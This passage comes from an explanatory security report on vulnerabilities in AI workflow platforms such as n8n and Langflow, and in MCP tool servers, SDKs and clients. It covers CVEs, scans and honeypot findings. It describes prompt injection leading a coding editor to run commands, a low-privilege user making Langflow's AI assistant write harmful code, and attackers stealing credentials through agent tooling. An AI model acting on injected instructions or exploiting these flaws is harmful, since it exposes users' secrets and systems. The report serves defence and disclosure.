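All the versions except the oldest are for n8n's 2.x line, and some later branches received their own fixes. CSA Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in n8n Platform* (2026), a notice from the country's cyber security agency, confirms that CVE-2026-44791 bypasses the fix for CVE-2026-42232. The Git flaws are more varied. One let users pass extra options to the Git program and read files from the server, and another let them read Git repositories that n8n had meant to block.

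Administrators who cannot upgrade at once can turn off the affected node, although n8n warns that this does not fully remove the risk. Turning off a node can also disrupt workflows that depend on it. For another flaw, CVE-2026-44789, the May notice suggests disabling the HTTP Request node, which many workflows use to call outside services.

### Permission rules with gaps

Some of n8n's flaws expose secrets even though the encryption and sandbox work properly. n8n decrypts a secret as usual but uses it on behalf of an unauthorized person, which makes n8n a confused deputy.

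NIST's *CVE-2026-54307 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in n8n that let an ordinary member with edit access to a shared workflow refer to other users' credentials, because n8n checked ownership in only some parts of its programming interface. The flaw affected installations where someone had shared at least one workflow with a member as an editor. n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.55, 2.25.7 and 2.26.2. In the shop, an employee who helps edit the newsletter workflow could have used the support agent's helpdesk token.

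A similar flaw from March, CVE-2026-33663, let a member obtain another user's secret in plain text. n8n looked up some credentials by name without checking who owned them, and a separate check skipped the same credential types. The flaw affected only the free Community Edition and only general-purpose web credentials, so a stored Slack or OpenAI credential was unaffected if it used n8n's dedicated type. The versions that fix the Merge node flaw also fix this one.

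CVE-2026-86996 is specific to agents. In n8n, one workflow can call another, and a workflow's owner can restrict which others may call it. n8n enforced this restriction when a workflow used the normal node for calling another, but not when someone attached the restricted workflow to an agent as a tool. Suppose the shop has a workflow that exports customer records for its accountant, and only the accounting workflow may call it. An employee who could build an agent could have attached the export as a tool and read the records, even though the settings still showed the restriction. n8n fixed this in versions 2.37.7 and 2.38.2.

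The programmers had added a new way to run workflows without applying an existing rule to it. Other September fixes suggest this kind of mistake was common. In CVE-2026-86993, a user with a special role could get n8n's log export feature to decrypt another project's credential and send it to an outside service along with the logs. In CVE-2026-86084, people could still log in through a single sign-on method after an administrator had turned it off.

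An external vault does not automatically prevent such mistakes. CVE-2026-33722 affected n8n installations that had connected one. n8n did not check whether users had permission to refer to a vault secret, so any logged-in user who guessed a secret's name could get its value in plain text. Geordie AI gives the fixed versions as 1.123.23 and 2.6.4. Stronger encryption inside the vault would not have helped, because n8n had legitimate access to the vault.

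### Langflow, Node-RED, Conductor and Trigger.dev

Attackers needed an account to exploit most of n8n's critical flaws, but they could exploit some of the worst flaws in other platforms without one, partly because those platforms did not require a password by default.

In late October 2026, IBM published a bulletin on four flaws in Langflow, an open-source platform for which it handles vulnerability reports. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that the flaws affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0 fixes them, and IBM offers no workaround for companies that cannot upgrade.

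Until version 1.13.0, Langflow also had automatic login turned on by default, which logs in every visitor as a superuser without a password. Its description in the code includes a warning that it is only for development, but a company that put Langflow online without turning it off would have given full control to anyone who could reach the server. One of the four flaws in IBM's bulletin is an incomplete fix to an automatic-login control, but IBM does not say whether turning the setting off protects older versions.

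Langflow can offer its workflows as tools over MCP, and IBM describes one flaw as remote code execution, without an account, through the function that lists those tools. In another flaw, a user with few privileges could make Langflow's built-in AI assistant, which writes workflow components, produce code that runs commands on the server. As in n8n's sandbox escapes, the harm comes from the platform running dangerous code with too much access, although here a model writes the code.

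Langflow had another serious flaw in 2026, CVE-2026-0768, which lets an attacker run Python code without logging in. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported in September that attackers were using it.

Netflix built Conductor to coordinate its internal services. Orkes now maintains it, and companies also use it to run AI agents. Its open-source version comes without authentication, according to Empirical Security's *September 2026 CVE of the Month* (2026). Workflows in Conductor can contain scripts, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58138* (2026) records that these ran without a sandbox, so anyone who could submit a workflow could run commands on the server. Wiz's *CVE-2025-26074* describes a flaw with the same cause a year earlier in a different script engine, but repairing that engine did not lead to a sandbox for all scripts.

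The table compares flaws for which a fixed version is known.

| Platform and flaw | Cause | Who could use it | Exposure | First fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-93680 | Faulty authentication | Anyone who could reach the server | Functions behind the login | 1.13.0 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-110186 | Weak control over generated code | Anyone who could reach the server | Code execution | 1.13.0 |
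| Langflow, CVE-2026-110193 | AI assistant could write harmful components | User with few privileges | Commands on the server | 1.13.0 |
| Node-RED, AIKIDO-2026-11080 | Unchecked values passed to Git | User with edit access | Options of the Git program | 4.1.11 |
| Conductor, CVE-2026-58138 | Scripts without a sandbox | Anyone who could reach the server | Commands on the server | 3.30.2 |
| Trigger.dev, CVE-2026-92773 | No ownership check when linking GitHub | User with an account | Other customers' GitHub repositories | 4.6.0 |

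Like one of n8n's Git flaws, the Node-RED flaw in the table arose because the platform passed a user's text to Git without preventing Git from reading it as an option. Node-RED also failed to check file paths in its library of saved items. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-71269* records that even a user with read-only access could read files elsewhere on the server, and that a user with write access could go on to run commands.

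Attackers were already exploiting a third Node-RED flaw, CVE-2026-58115, in November, according to Arghire's *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks* (2026). Siemens scores the flaw 10 in an industrial product that can include Node-RED, and fixed the product in version 4.3.4.1. Only flaws that attackers can exploit without an account can score 10.

Trigger.dev's flaw is closer to the account-linking attacks that Luo and colleagues studied. When a user connected GitHub, Trigger.dev did not verify that the user controlled the GitHub installation. An attacker could attach a victim's installation to their own organisation and gain whatever access the victim had granted. According to CraftedSignal's *Authentication Bypass in Trigger.dev via GitHub App Installation Binding* (2026), this could include source code and the secrets used to build and release software. The attacker would not need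 to run code on Trigger.dev's servers or decrypt anything there.

### What CVE counts and scores can show

A CVE record is useful for deciding what to upgrade because it usually gives the affected versions, the cause and the access an attacker needs. Certain mistakes recur across records, such as filters that block code written one way but miss the same code written another way. The records are much less useful for ranking platforms by safety.

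GCVE's page for n8n lists 368 vulnerabilities, but it labels records by the feed they came from, so it may count the same flaw more than once. Conversely, the single record CVE-2026-25049 covers the work of up to ten researchers, including two separate escapes that Pillar reported. Some flaws are listed before they have a CVE. Aikido, a security company, first listed the Node-RED flaw with Git under its own number. Counts also depend on when a company publishes. IBM released records for 29 other Langflow flaws on a single day in October.

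A high CVE count may mean that a product has poor code, or that many people have examined it and its maintainers publish the flaws found. n8n's code is public, and its flaws drew much attention after December 2025. A hosted service such as Zapier can repair a flaw without asking customers to upgrade, and may never publish a CVE for it. CVE counts can also miss unsafe defaults such as Langflow's automatic login, which left servers open to strangers whether or not anyone had recorded a vulnerability.

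Severity scores vary with the scoring method and who applies it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54307* (2026) rates that flaw 8.5 (high) under CVSS version 4.0 and 9.6 (critical) under version 3. CVE-2025-68613 has a score of 9.9 in The Hacker News and 8.8 in Rapid7's table. Pillar rates CVE-2026-25049 at 10, while The Hacker News lists it at 9.4.

CVSS 4.0 includes ratings for harm to other systems, which should capture the danger of stolen credentials, but scorers have applied them inconsistently. The March flaw in the Merge node and the September sandbox escape can both let an attacker run commands on the n8n server and so reach all its stored secrets. Scorers rated the harm to other systems as high for the Merge flaw and none for the escape. Partly for this reason, the Merge flaw has a score of 9.4 and the escape 7.7.

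A company on n8n's 2.x line had to upgrade seven times between February and September 2026 to stay patched against the flaws described here. Many companies fell behind. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) cites a July scan in which 76% of the exposed servers with a readable version had at least one critical flaw.

A company with limited time would do better to compare each flaw with its own setup than to rely on the scores alone. The shop publishes no forms, so CVE-2026-21858 would not have affected it, despite its score of 10. CVE-2026-54307 has a lower score, but if the shop's staff shared workflows, any member with edit access to one could have used the helpdesk token to read all 2,000 tickets.

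## Published vulnerabilities in tool servers and MCP software

An n8n administrator can follow one set of advisories, but MCP software includes thousands of tool servers and the many client programs that connect to them. Developers often build both with official development kits, which are libraries of ready-made code. A flaw in a server mainly endangers its operator and the services it connects to. A flaw in a kit can affect every program built with it, and a flaw in a client can let a hostile server attack the user.

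### Flaws in tool servers

When a file tool reads a file outside the folder it is supposed to stay in, it returns a normal result and doesn't crash. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes a program built to find such flaws. The program uses a language model to read each tool's description and choose which of 74 checks apply. It then runs the tool with many varied inputs and monitors which files, commands and network addresses the tool uses. It uses fixed rules, not the model, to determine whether the tool has done something wrong.

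The researchers sent these inputs directly to the tools, without an agent. They argue that a server should never trust values a model fills in, because a stranger's text may have influenced those values. They also found that six agent frameworks could run a tool call even when the model had only repeated text someone gave it.

The study began with 13,875 records from a public collection. Keeping only GitHub projects with at least ten stars, and dropping archived projects, clients and duplicates, left 2,222. Of these, 1,404 were in Python or JavaScript, were still available and contained at least one tool. Only 273 of those installed, started and completed at least one call. These 273 servers contained 3,405 tools.

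The program reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers tried to reproduce each one and read the code to see what the server was meant to do. They rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 flaws affected 343 tools in 118 servers, or 43% of the servers tested.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflected output | The tool returns text from its input without making it safe to display | 115 |
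| Path traversal | The tool reaches files outside its permitted folder | 64 |
| Log injection | The input can forge entries in a log | 58 |
| Request forgery | The server contacts an address it should not | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | The tool includes sensitive data in what it sends | 5 |
| Command injection | Part of the input runs as a command | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | The tool fails to clean up after itself | 1 |

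Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the total. Both usually need a second weakness to cause harm, such as a web page that runs the returned text as code. Path traversal is more worrying for a company like the shop. If the shop's tool server had a file tool with this flaw, an intruder might be able to read the database password and payment key from its settings.

The 43% figure may not apply to servers like the shop's. The researchers had to leave out many servers that needed a login to an outside service, which are the ones most likely to hold valuable secrets. Some of the 273 servers they included barely ran. On one, only one of 123 tools ever succeeded, because the rest failed at login.

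The researchers probably undercounted the flaws in the servers they tested. Most tools got 60 seconds of testing, and 22 of the 253 flaws appeared only in longer tests of 34 servers. Three repeated runs each produced 427 to 436 possible flaws before manual review, but only 342 appeared in all three. Some servers also damaged the test machine. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened.

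Whether something is a flaw can depend on the tool's purpose. Ananto and colleagues compared their program with an earlier one, VIPER-MCP, which confirmed 11 exploits on the same servers. Four of those exploits were on servers where the new program found nothing, all in tools meant to run code or commands. They did not count these four because the tools had worked as intended.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 reportable flaws, including path traversal and SQL injection.

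### The same mistake at Google, JPMorgan and public bodies

Some tools fetch a web address that the agent supplies. If the server does not check where the address leads, whoever steers the agent can make the server contact internal machines that outsiders cannot reach. This flaw is called server-side request forgery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed it after reports from the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin.

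CVE-2026-14540, a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity score of 8.0. The server did not check the network address behind a request and followed redirects too freely. The fix lets operators allow or block ranges of addresses.

According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. One checked addresses against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so it introduced the flaw when it added that feature. n8n made a similar mistake by letting agents call restricted workflows without applying the restriction.

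In May, Mohiuddin had argued that request forgery was a structural problem and predicted that teams with no code in common would all produce it. The five fixes support his argument, but they do not show how common the flaw is, because he was looking for it. Request forgery made up only seven of the 253 flaws that Ananto and colleagues verified, though the true count is somewhat higher because their program missed five more cases in a single WordPress server. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal servers still have open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

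Request forgery would be dangerous on the shop's network because the shop's tool server accepts calls from any program that can reach it. Suppose the shop installed a second server that reads product pages for the agent. If that server had this flaw and could send a suitable request, an attacker might use it to call the refund function.

Anthropic also made basic mistakes in its reference Git server, which it published as an example for other developers. In January 2026 the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in it. One tool could create a repository in any folder on the machine (CVE-2025-68143). The server also accepted requests for repositories other than the one its operator had chosen (CVE-2025-68145). Finally, it passed a caller's text to Git in a way that let Git read it as an option (CVE-2025-68144), as n8n and Node-RED had done. Cyata showed that an attacker could combine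 the flaws with Anthropic's separate file server to run commands. Anthropic removed the repository-creation tool in version 2025.9.25 and fixed the other two flaws in 2025.12.18.

### What the specification requires on authorization

Input checks matter more when untrusted programs can call a server. MCP launched in November 2024 without authorization rules, and the project has added or revised them in every version since. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers from the first year probably rely on assumptions the project has since abandoned.

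| Version | Main change to authorization |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | First rules, using OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must request tokens for one particular server |
| November 2025 | New recommended way for clients to identify themselves to a login service |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service has answered them; the older method of registering clients is on its way out |

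The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol is the latest. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) states that this version requires OAuth 2.1, but authorization as a whole is still optional. The protocol's working draft also keeps authorization optional, and the project lists only minor changes since the July version.

For those who do adopt authorization, the Model Context Protocol's rules separate duties from recommendations.

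| Party | Must | Should |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client | Name the intended server when it requests a token; check the login service's identifier if one arrives | Request only the permissions it needs |
| Tool server | Publish which login service it uses; reject invalid tokens | Tell clients which permissions a call needs |
| Login service | Follow OAuth 2.1 | Send its identifier with each response |

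The identifier helps the client notice when the answer comes from the wrong login service. Login services do not have to send it, so a client may still proceed without it. The project expects to require it in a later version.

*Exposed by Design* found that 91.8% of the servers it audited lacked OAuth. Some of these may have used API keys or served only public data, so the figure does not show how many were open to misuse.

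The rules also fit some agents poorly. In *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026), lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky write that authorization still assumes a person who approves access in a browser. Many agents now run in the cloud while their user is absent. The maintainers want to replace these agents' pasted API keys and long-lived tokens with identities that servers can recognise. They also plan to promote a method that makes a client prove it holds a private key when it uses a token, so a stolen token alone would be useless. An optional extension already lets companies control access to MCP servers centrally, and it has been stable since June 2026, according to *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026).

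If the shop turned on authorization, the hypothetical product-page server could no longer trigger refunds, because it would have no valid token. An intruder on the workflow platform still could, by using the platform's token. Authorization would not stop prompt injection either, because the request would come from an authorized client.

### Stolen credentials through the Python kit

In September 2026 the maintainers of the official MCP Python SDK disclosed that a hostile tool server could obtain a client's OAuth credentials during sign-in. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) explains that a client asks the tool server which login service to use, and affected versions of the SDK did not always check the answer. The client could therefore send its secret to a service the attacker had chosen.

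The client also sent the one-time sign-in code and the PKCE proof that normally makes a stolen code useless. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, showed in a test that an attacker could exchange these for a valid token with all the application's permissions. The client secret would keep working until someone changed it.

The flaw affects applications that use the kit as a client over the web, sign in with one of its four OAuth components, and may connect to a server they do not fully control. Servers built with the kit and clients of local servers are unaffected. The shop's platform would also have been safe, but only because it does not use OAuth with the tool server.

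Two of the components let programs sign in without a person present. The flaw scores 7.5 for these and 6.5 for the component where a person has to start the sign-in. That person would probably not notice anything, because the login page is genuine.

Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix, but it has no effect on the two unattended components until the developer specifies which login service the credentials belong to. In version 1.30.0, the warning about this uses a category that Python hides by default, so a company could upgrade, see no warning and remain exposed to the higher-rated form of the flaw. Developers also have to clear old client registrations once, because these aren't linked to a particular login service. As of 29 September the flaw had no CVE, so a company that relied on CVE alerts might not have heard about it.

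The July specification addresses this problem by requiring clients to store credentials separately for each login service and not use them with another (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Checking the login service's identifier would not have been enough on its own because, according to the authorization rules, the check gives no protection if the client learned which identifier to expect from an unreliable source. The kit's release notes listed the new checks on 7 September, about six weeks after the specification came out.

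The only workaround for older versions is to connect solely to trusted servers, but a server can change after a company has decided to trust it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that 370 had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Most of these moves may be harmless, but a company that approved a server by name might not notice that its requests now go to a different host.

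### OpenCode's quiet patch

Until September 2026, a remote tool server could run commands on a developer's Windows machine when the developer signed in to it through OpenCode, a popular coding agent that runs locally. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) explains that the server supplied the address of the login page, and OpenCode passed it to a helper that inserted it into a system command without sanitizing it. The flaw also affected the Linux environment inside Windows, but not ordinary Linux or macOS.

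The fix was to update the helper, a widely used package. Someone had reported the risk in 2023 and the package's maintainers had since fixed it, but OpenCode was still using an older release. Checking that the address began with "https" would not have helped, because an ordinary web address could carry the harmful text. Another MCP program, mcp-remote, had an almost identical flaw (CVE-2025-6514) in July 2025.

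Pillar, which also found escapes from n8n's sandbox, reported the flaw on 29 August 2026. OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed it in version 1.18.33 on 28 September but did not request a CVE or publish an advisory. It described the code change as a refactor, which normally means tidying code without changing what it does. Pillar made the flaw public on 19 October.

*Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports Pillar's criticism that security scanners and automatic alerts will not identify the vulnerable versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Anomaly replied that malicious tool servers were outside its threat model. Its security policy places user-configured servers outside its "trust boundary".

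Pillar's complaint is fair. n8n also delayed an advisory, but eventually published it. Anomaly had published advisories for other OpenCode flaws that year, so its users could reasonably assume that an update without an advisory was not urgent.

Pillar's proposed severity score of 9.8 looks too high, because the attack works only if the developer has added the server and then starts the sign-in. Under version 3 of CVSS, a flaw that requires the victim to act cannot score above 9.6.

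Anomaly's defence conflicts with the Model Context Protocol's security guidance for clients, which is to check every address a server sends and never open one through a system command. A developer who adds a remote server accepts that it will see some data and influence the agent, which is very different from letting it run programs on their computer.

### The dispute over launching local servers

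Local tool servers are a harder case because the client is supposed to run a program. The client's settings contain a command that starts the server. The kit runs this command and exchanges messages with the server through standard input and output (stdio). Anyone who can change the command can therefore run any program with the client's access.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports what it calls a critical flaw in the design of MCP. OX, which sells security software, ran commands on six live platforms and lists ten affected products. Some of these products let people enter launch settings through a web page without logging in. In the coding editor Windsurf, prompt injection could run a command without any action by the user. OX also submitted a harmless test version of a malicious server to 11 public directories, and nine accepted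 it.

OX asked Anthropic to change the official kits to run only approved commands, or only servers described in a manifest. According to OX, Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was expected, that the launch mechanism was a secure default and that developers were responsible for making input safe.

In the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the maintainers reason that a malicious local server can already run any code once someone starts it, so the protocol's software does not try to protect the client from it. The policy states that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. Other companies took a similar view. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, quotes Cursor's reply that users must approve changes to the settings file. The post also says that after OX's first report, Anthropic changed only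 its documentation, which now advises caution with stdio.

The maintainers' reasoning holds when a user knowingly installs a server. But in most of OX's cases, an outsider chose the command, and nobody with authority over the machine had agreed to run it. That leaves the question of who should have stopped the outsider's text from reaching the launch settings.

Most of that responsibility lies with the application. The kit receives a command as text, with nothing to show whether it came from the owner's settings or a stranger's web form. The application has that information and can reject the command. All ten products on OX's list belong to other developers, and OX marks three of them (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) as patched. These fixes did not require a change to MCP.

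OX's proposed changes would also help less than it suggests. Upsonic, one of the products OX listed, already allowed only approved commands, but attackers could get around this through the arguments they gave to an approved program. Launching only from manifests would keep a stranger's text out of the command, but someone would still have to check the manifests, since OX's test showed how easily a malicious server can get into a public directory.

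The figure of 150 million downloads is a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because a program that uses the kit is exposed only if an outsider can influence its launch settings. Someone who installs a well-known server on their own laptop is not exposed merely because the kit can run commands.

Still, the maintainers bear some responsibility. When ten products contain much the same mistake, the kit probably made it too easy to make. The project was also slow to cover part of the problem. A Model Context Protocol proposal acknowledged that the specification did not address the risks of installing local servers with one click. The November 2025 version then asked clients to get the user's explicit consent first, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). The security guidance now requires these clients to show the full command before running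 it, and recommends running the server in a sandbox.

Consent helps when the user is the victim, but not when the attacker is the user of a hosted product and can approve their own command. Such a product should offer only servers its operator has already configured, as OX also recommends. The kits could make that the default and let developers turn on free-form commands when they need them. The application would still have to check its input, but a developer who had never thought about the risk would start with the safer setting.

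## Scans, decoy servers and exploitation records

A published flaw shows what an attacker could do, but not how many servers are open to attack or whether anyone attacks them. To count exposed servers, researchers scan the internet, contacting large numbers of addresses and identifying the software from the replies. To observe attacks, they put decoy servers, or honeypots, online and record what intruders do. They also look for known attack requests in the traffic of real systems.

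### How many n8n servers are exposed

Attias estimated that CVE-2026-21858, the flaw in n8n's public forms, affected about 100,000 servers, nearly four times the 26,512 hosts that Censys counted. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans for vulnerable systems, first found more than 105,000 vulnerable instances out of over 230,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its estimate later fell to about 59,500.

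Censys counted hosts and Shadowserver counted instances, and one host can run several instances. Scanners also have to work out which version a server runs. Censys's published search looks for n8n versions below 1.121.0, so it probably misses servers that don't reveal their version. The counts depend on the scan date too, because administrators upgrade or disconnect servers once a flaw becomes public.

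Even the total number of n8n servers is uncertain. In March 2026 Intel 471, which sells threat intelligence, found 71,537 exposed instances through the scanning service Shodan, less than a third of Shadowserver's earlier total.

An attack also needs a suitable form-based workflow, as Rapid7 notes, and a version number doesn't show whether a server has one. *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026) reports that Horizon3.ai, which tests its customers' defences, checked their production systems and found that the flaw affected none of them, including those on vulnerable versions. Companies that pay for such tests may be more careful than most. Still, the number of servers an attacker could have taken over with this flaw was probably well below the published counts.

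Version counts are a better guide to how many companies upgrade late. A server that lacks this fix probably lacks others too, and some of those flaws don't depend on a particular kind of form.

### Tool servers on the public internet

The security company Trend Micro, which now publishes its research as TrendAI, has scanned twice for MCP servers that anyone can use. In July 2025, TrendAI's *MCP Security* reported 492 servers that required no login and did not encrypt their traffic. Together they offered 1,402 tools, and at least eight of the servers could create, change or delete cloud resources.

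A few months later the number had risen to 1,467, according to TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*. Seventy hosts had a tool for running database queries, and at least three servers gave access to patients' medical records. TrendAI attributes the increase to rapid and insecure adoption of MCP. But the total number of MCP servers was also growing, and without knowing that total, nobody can tell whether the share of open servers rose.

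Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing total in a larger study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each one the opening message of an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers then checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

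| How a client logs in | Servers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure greatly overstates the share of servers that would leak something valuable. But a single open server can do serious harm. One in the sample was a company's internal customer database that someone had put online without a login by mistake. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

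Zhou and colleagues also found flaws in servers with OAuth. They could fully test 119 of them and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common kind, on 96.6% of the servers, involved the function that lets new client programs register automatically. The researchers tested only servers that offered automatic registration, so the sample leans towards servers with this kind of flaw. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected.

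According to the table, 69.55% of servers lacked OAuth, well below the 91.8% in *Exposed by Design*. That study drew its candidates from eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and MCP directories, which may contain more hobby projects. Of 464 servers that it confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared by the next, about three days later. The paper interprets this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, but short-lived demonstrations or unreliable hosting would produce the same pattern.

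Estimates of the number of public MCP servers therefore vary even more than those for n8n. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 640 over four runs in July 2026, while Censys had counted more than 21,000 by May.

OX Security studied directory listings, where many developers find servers. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), written by OX's own research lead, reports that 15,465 listings from five directories led to 5,095 different hostnames.

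About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked. The most worrying result is that six, about 0.1% of all the hostnames, belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server. Another 0.45% of the hostnames went through consumer tunnelling services, which suggests that the servers were running on personal computers. OX also reports that 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, which may matter to a company with rules about where its data can go but isn't a security weakness in itself.

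Scans and directories show little about what a server can reach. If the shop's workflow platform were reachable from the internet, a scan might identify its version but not the helpdesk and chat tokens stored in it. The scan would miss the shop's tool server, which has the largest blast radius, because that server is on the internal network.

### Long-lived keys

In April 2025 the security company Trail of Bits examined how MCP software stored the keys to outside services. Its *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* describes keys kept in plain text files, often ones that every user and program on the computer could read. Official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps took their keys from such files or from the command that started them. Some users typed keys into the chat instead, and the coding editors Cursor and Windsurf saved conversations in files that others on the computer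 could read.

A community-built server for the design program Figma saved its token in a file that other users might also have been able to change. An attacker could have replaced the token with their own, and the victim would then have saved confidential designs in the attacker's account. The account-linking flaws that Luo and colleagues found can have the same result.

Trail of Bits gave examples but did not measure how common the practice was. Later in 2025, the security company Astrix analysed more than 5,200 open-source servers, according to ReversingLabs. Astrix reports that about 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, which developers rarely replace. Only 8.5% used OAuth. Servers received 79% of the API keys through environment variables. This keeps the keys out of the source code, but an intruder who can run commands can still read them,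 as with n8n.

TrendAI's second report found a similar pattern in a larger collection. In 48% of more than 19,000 server code bases, the developers' instructions recommended keeping secrets in plain-text settings files, though some operators may have chosen something safer.

The 29% that Zhou and colleagues measured in 2026 and Astrix's earlier 53% cover different kinds of secrets, so the lower figure does not mean that servers have improved. Zhou and colleagues looked at the secret a client needs to reach the server, while Astrix looked at the secrets a server needs for its own work, such as a key to the service behind it. The shop's tool server would count as having no login in the first study, although it holds a payment key that never expires. Astrix's figure, though older, is more relevant to the damage an intruder could do with a captured server.

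Long-lived keys are also common in large commercial products. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, from the identity management vendor Okta, found that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, can use one. An administrator creates the key in the outside service and uploads it to Microsoft, and Copilot then sends it with every request. The figure does not measure how often customers choose this method.

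### Connectors that change after approval

PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 of them (37%) changed in some way.

| Change | Number |
| --- | --- |
| New tools | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began to add instructions to the model's context | 283 |
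| New OAuth permissions requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools to create, edit or delete | 21 |

Few of these changes involved OAuth permissions. At most 86 connectors (3.4%) requested a new one, and the true number is lower because some requested many. Slack's connector went from one permission to 34, and the connector for Brex, which offers business accounts and cards, added 16.

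New tools were far more common, and they can increase an agent's power even if the permissions stay the same. As Fernandes and colleagues found on older platforms, a token often allows more than the software that uses it offers. A developer can then add a tool that uses the unused permission without asking the user to approve anything. OpenAI had marked 196 of the new ChatGPT tools as destructive, meaning they can delete or overwrite data.

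Suppose the developer of the shop's tool server added a function for editing customer records. The database password already allows edits, so the server's blast radius would remain at 30,000 pairs. The agent's would rise from 17,050 to 27,050, because a prompt injection could now change any of the 10,000 records. A review that compared only the permissions before and after would miss this increase.

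### What decoy servers recorded

In late 2025 nobody seemed to be attacking MCP servers in particular. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up three kinds of decoy: one without a login, one that required an API key, and one that imitated a developer's machine with an exposed key. Scanners found every decoy within days but sent only the routine probes that any machine on the internet receives.

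Nearly all the companies that publish such studies sell security products, so they have a reason to emphasise danger. GreyNoise sells them too, which makes its report of no attacks more believable. In *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), the security blog mbgsec suggested that the test had a gap because none of the decoys imitated a server whose code was published on GitHub.

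A decoy from the following year had a very different result. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment in which researchers left an MCP server online without a login from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources contacted it, 596 of them used MCP, and 24 went on to exploit it. Those 24 ran 628 system commands, read files 255 times and looked in the server's store of secrets 248 times. Nineteen of them were searching for credentials.

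Tool calls grew from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but with only 24 active sources, a few busy intruders could account for most of that growth. Three of the stolen credentials were later used in attempts against a live Amazon cloud account, and in two of those cases somebody used the account to run AI models. This practice, known as LLMjacking, makes the account's owner pay for the models.

Techzine reports that decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. That total covers AI systems in general, so it isn't a count of attacks on tool servers. The attackers looked for exposed models and MCP servers and sold access to what they found. Pillar also observed a separate campaign that searched systematically for MCP servers, apparently to prepare a way into the networks behind them.

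*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives the most detailed account of intruders' behaviour. Wiz ran decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise, Node-RED and other products. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It can hold the keys for all those providers and also connect to tool servers.

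Attackers on the LiteLLM decoys abused a function that lets users test an MCP server's settings before saving them. The function ran whatever launch command the settings contained, and the attackers used it to install cryptocurrency miners. These attacks exploited the kind of mistake OX had warned about in its dispute with Anthropic over local servers. A separate flaw in LiteLLM's login check let attackers in with a meaningless token.

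The intruders wanted credentials as well as computing power. Some searched the running program's memory for LiteLLM's master key because it was not in any file, which required knowing how LiteLLM works internally. Others queried the gateway to find out which company's model was behind it. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the key or simply use the model at the owner's expense. On a Langflow decoy, an intruder hid mining software in a folder named after Anthropic's coding tool, where an administrator would be less likely to question it.

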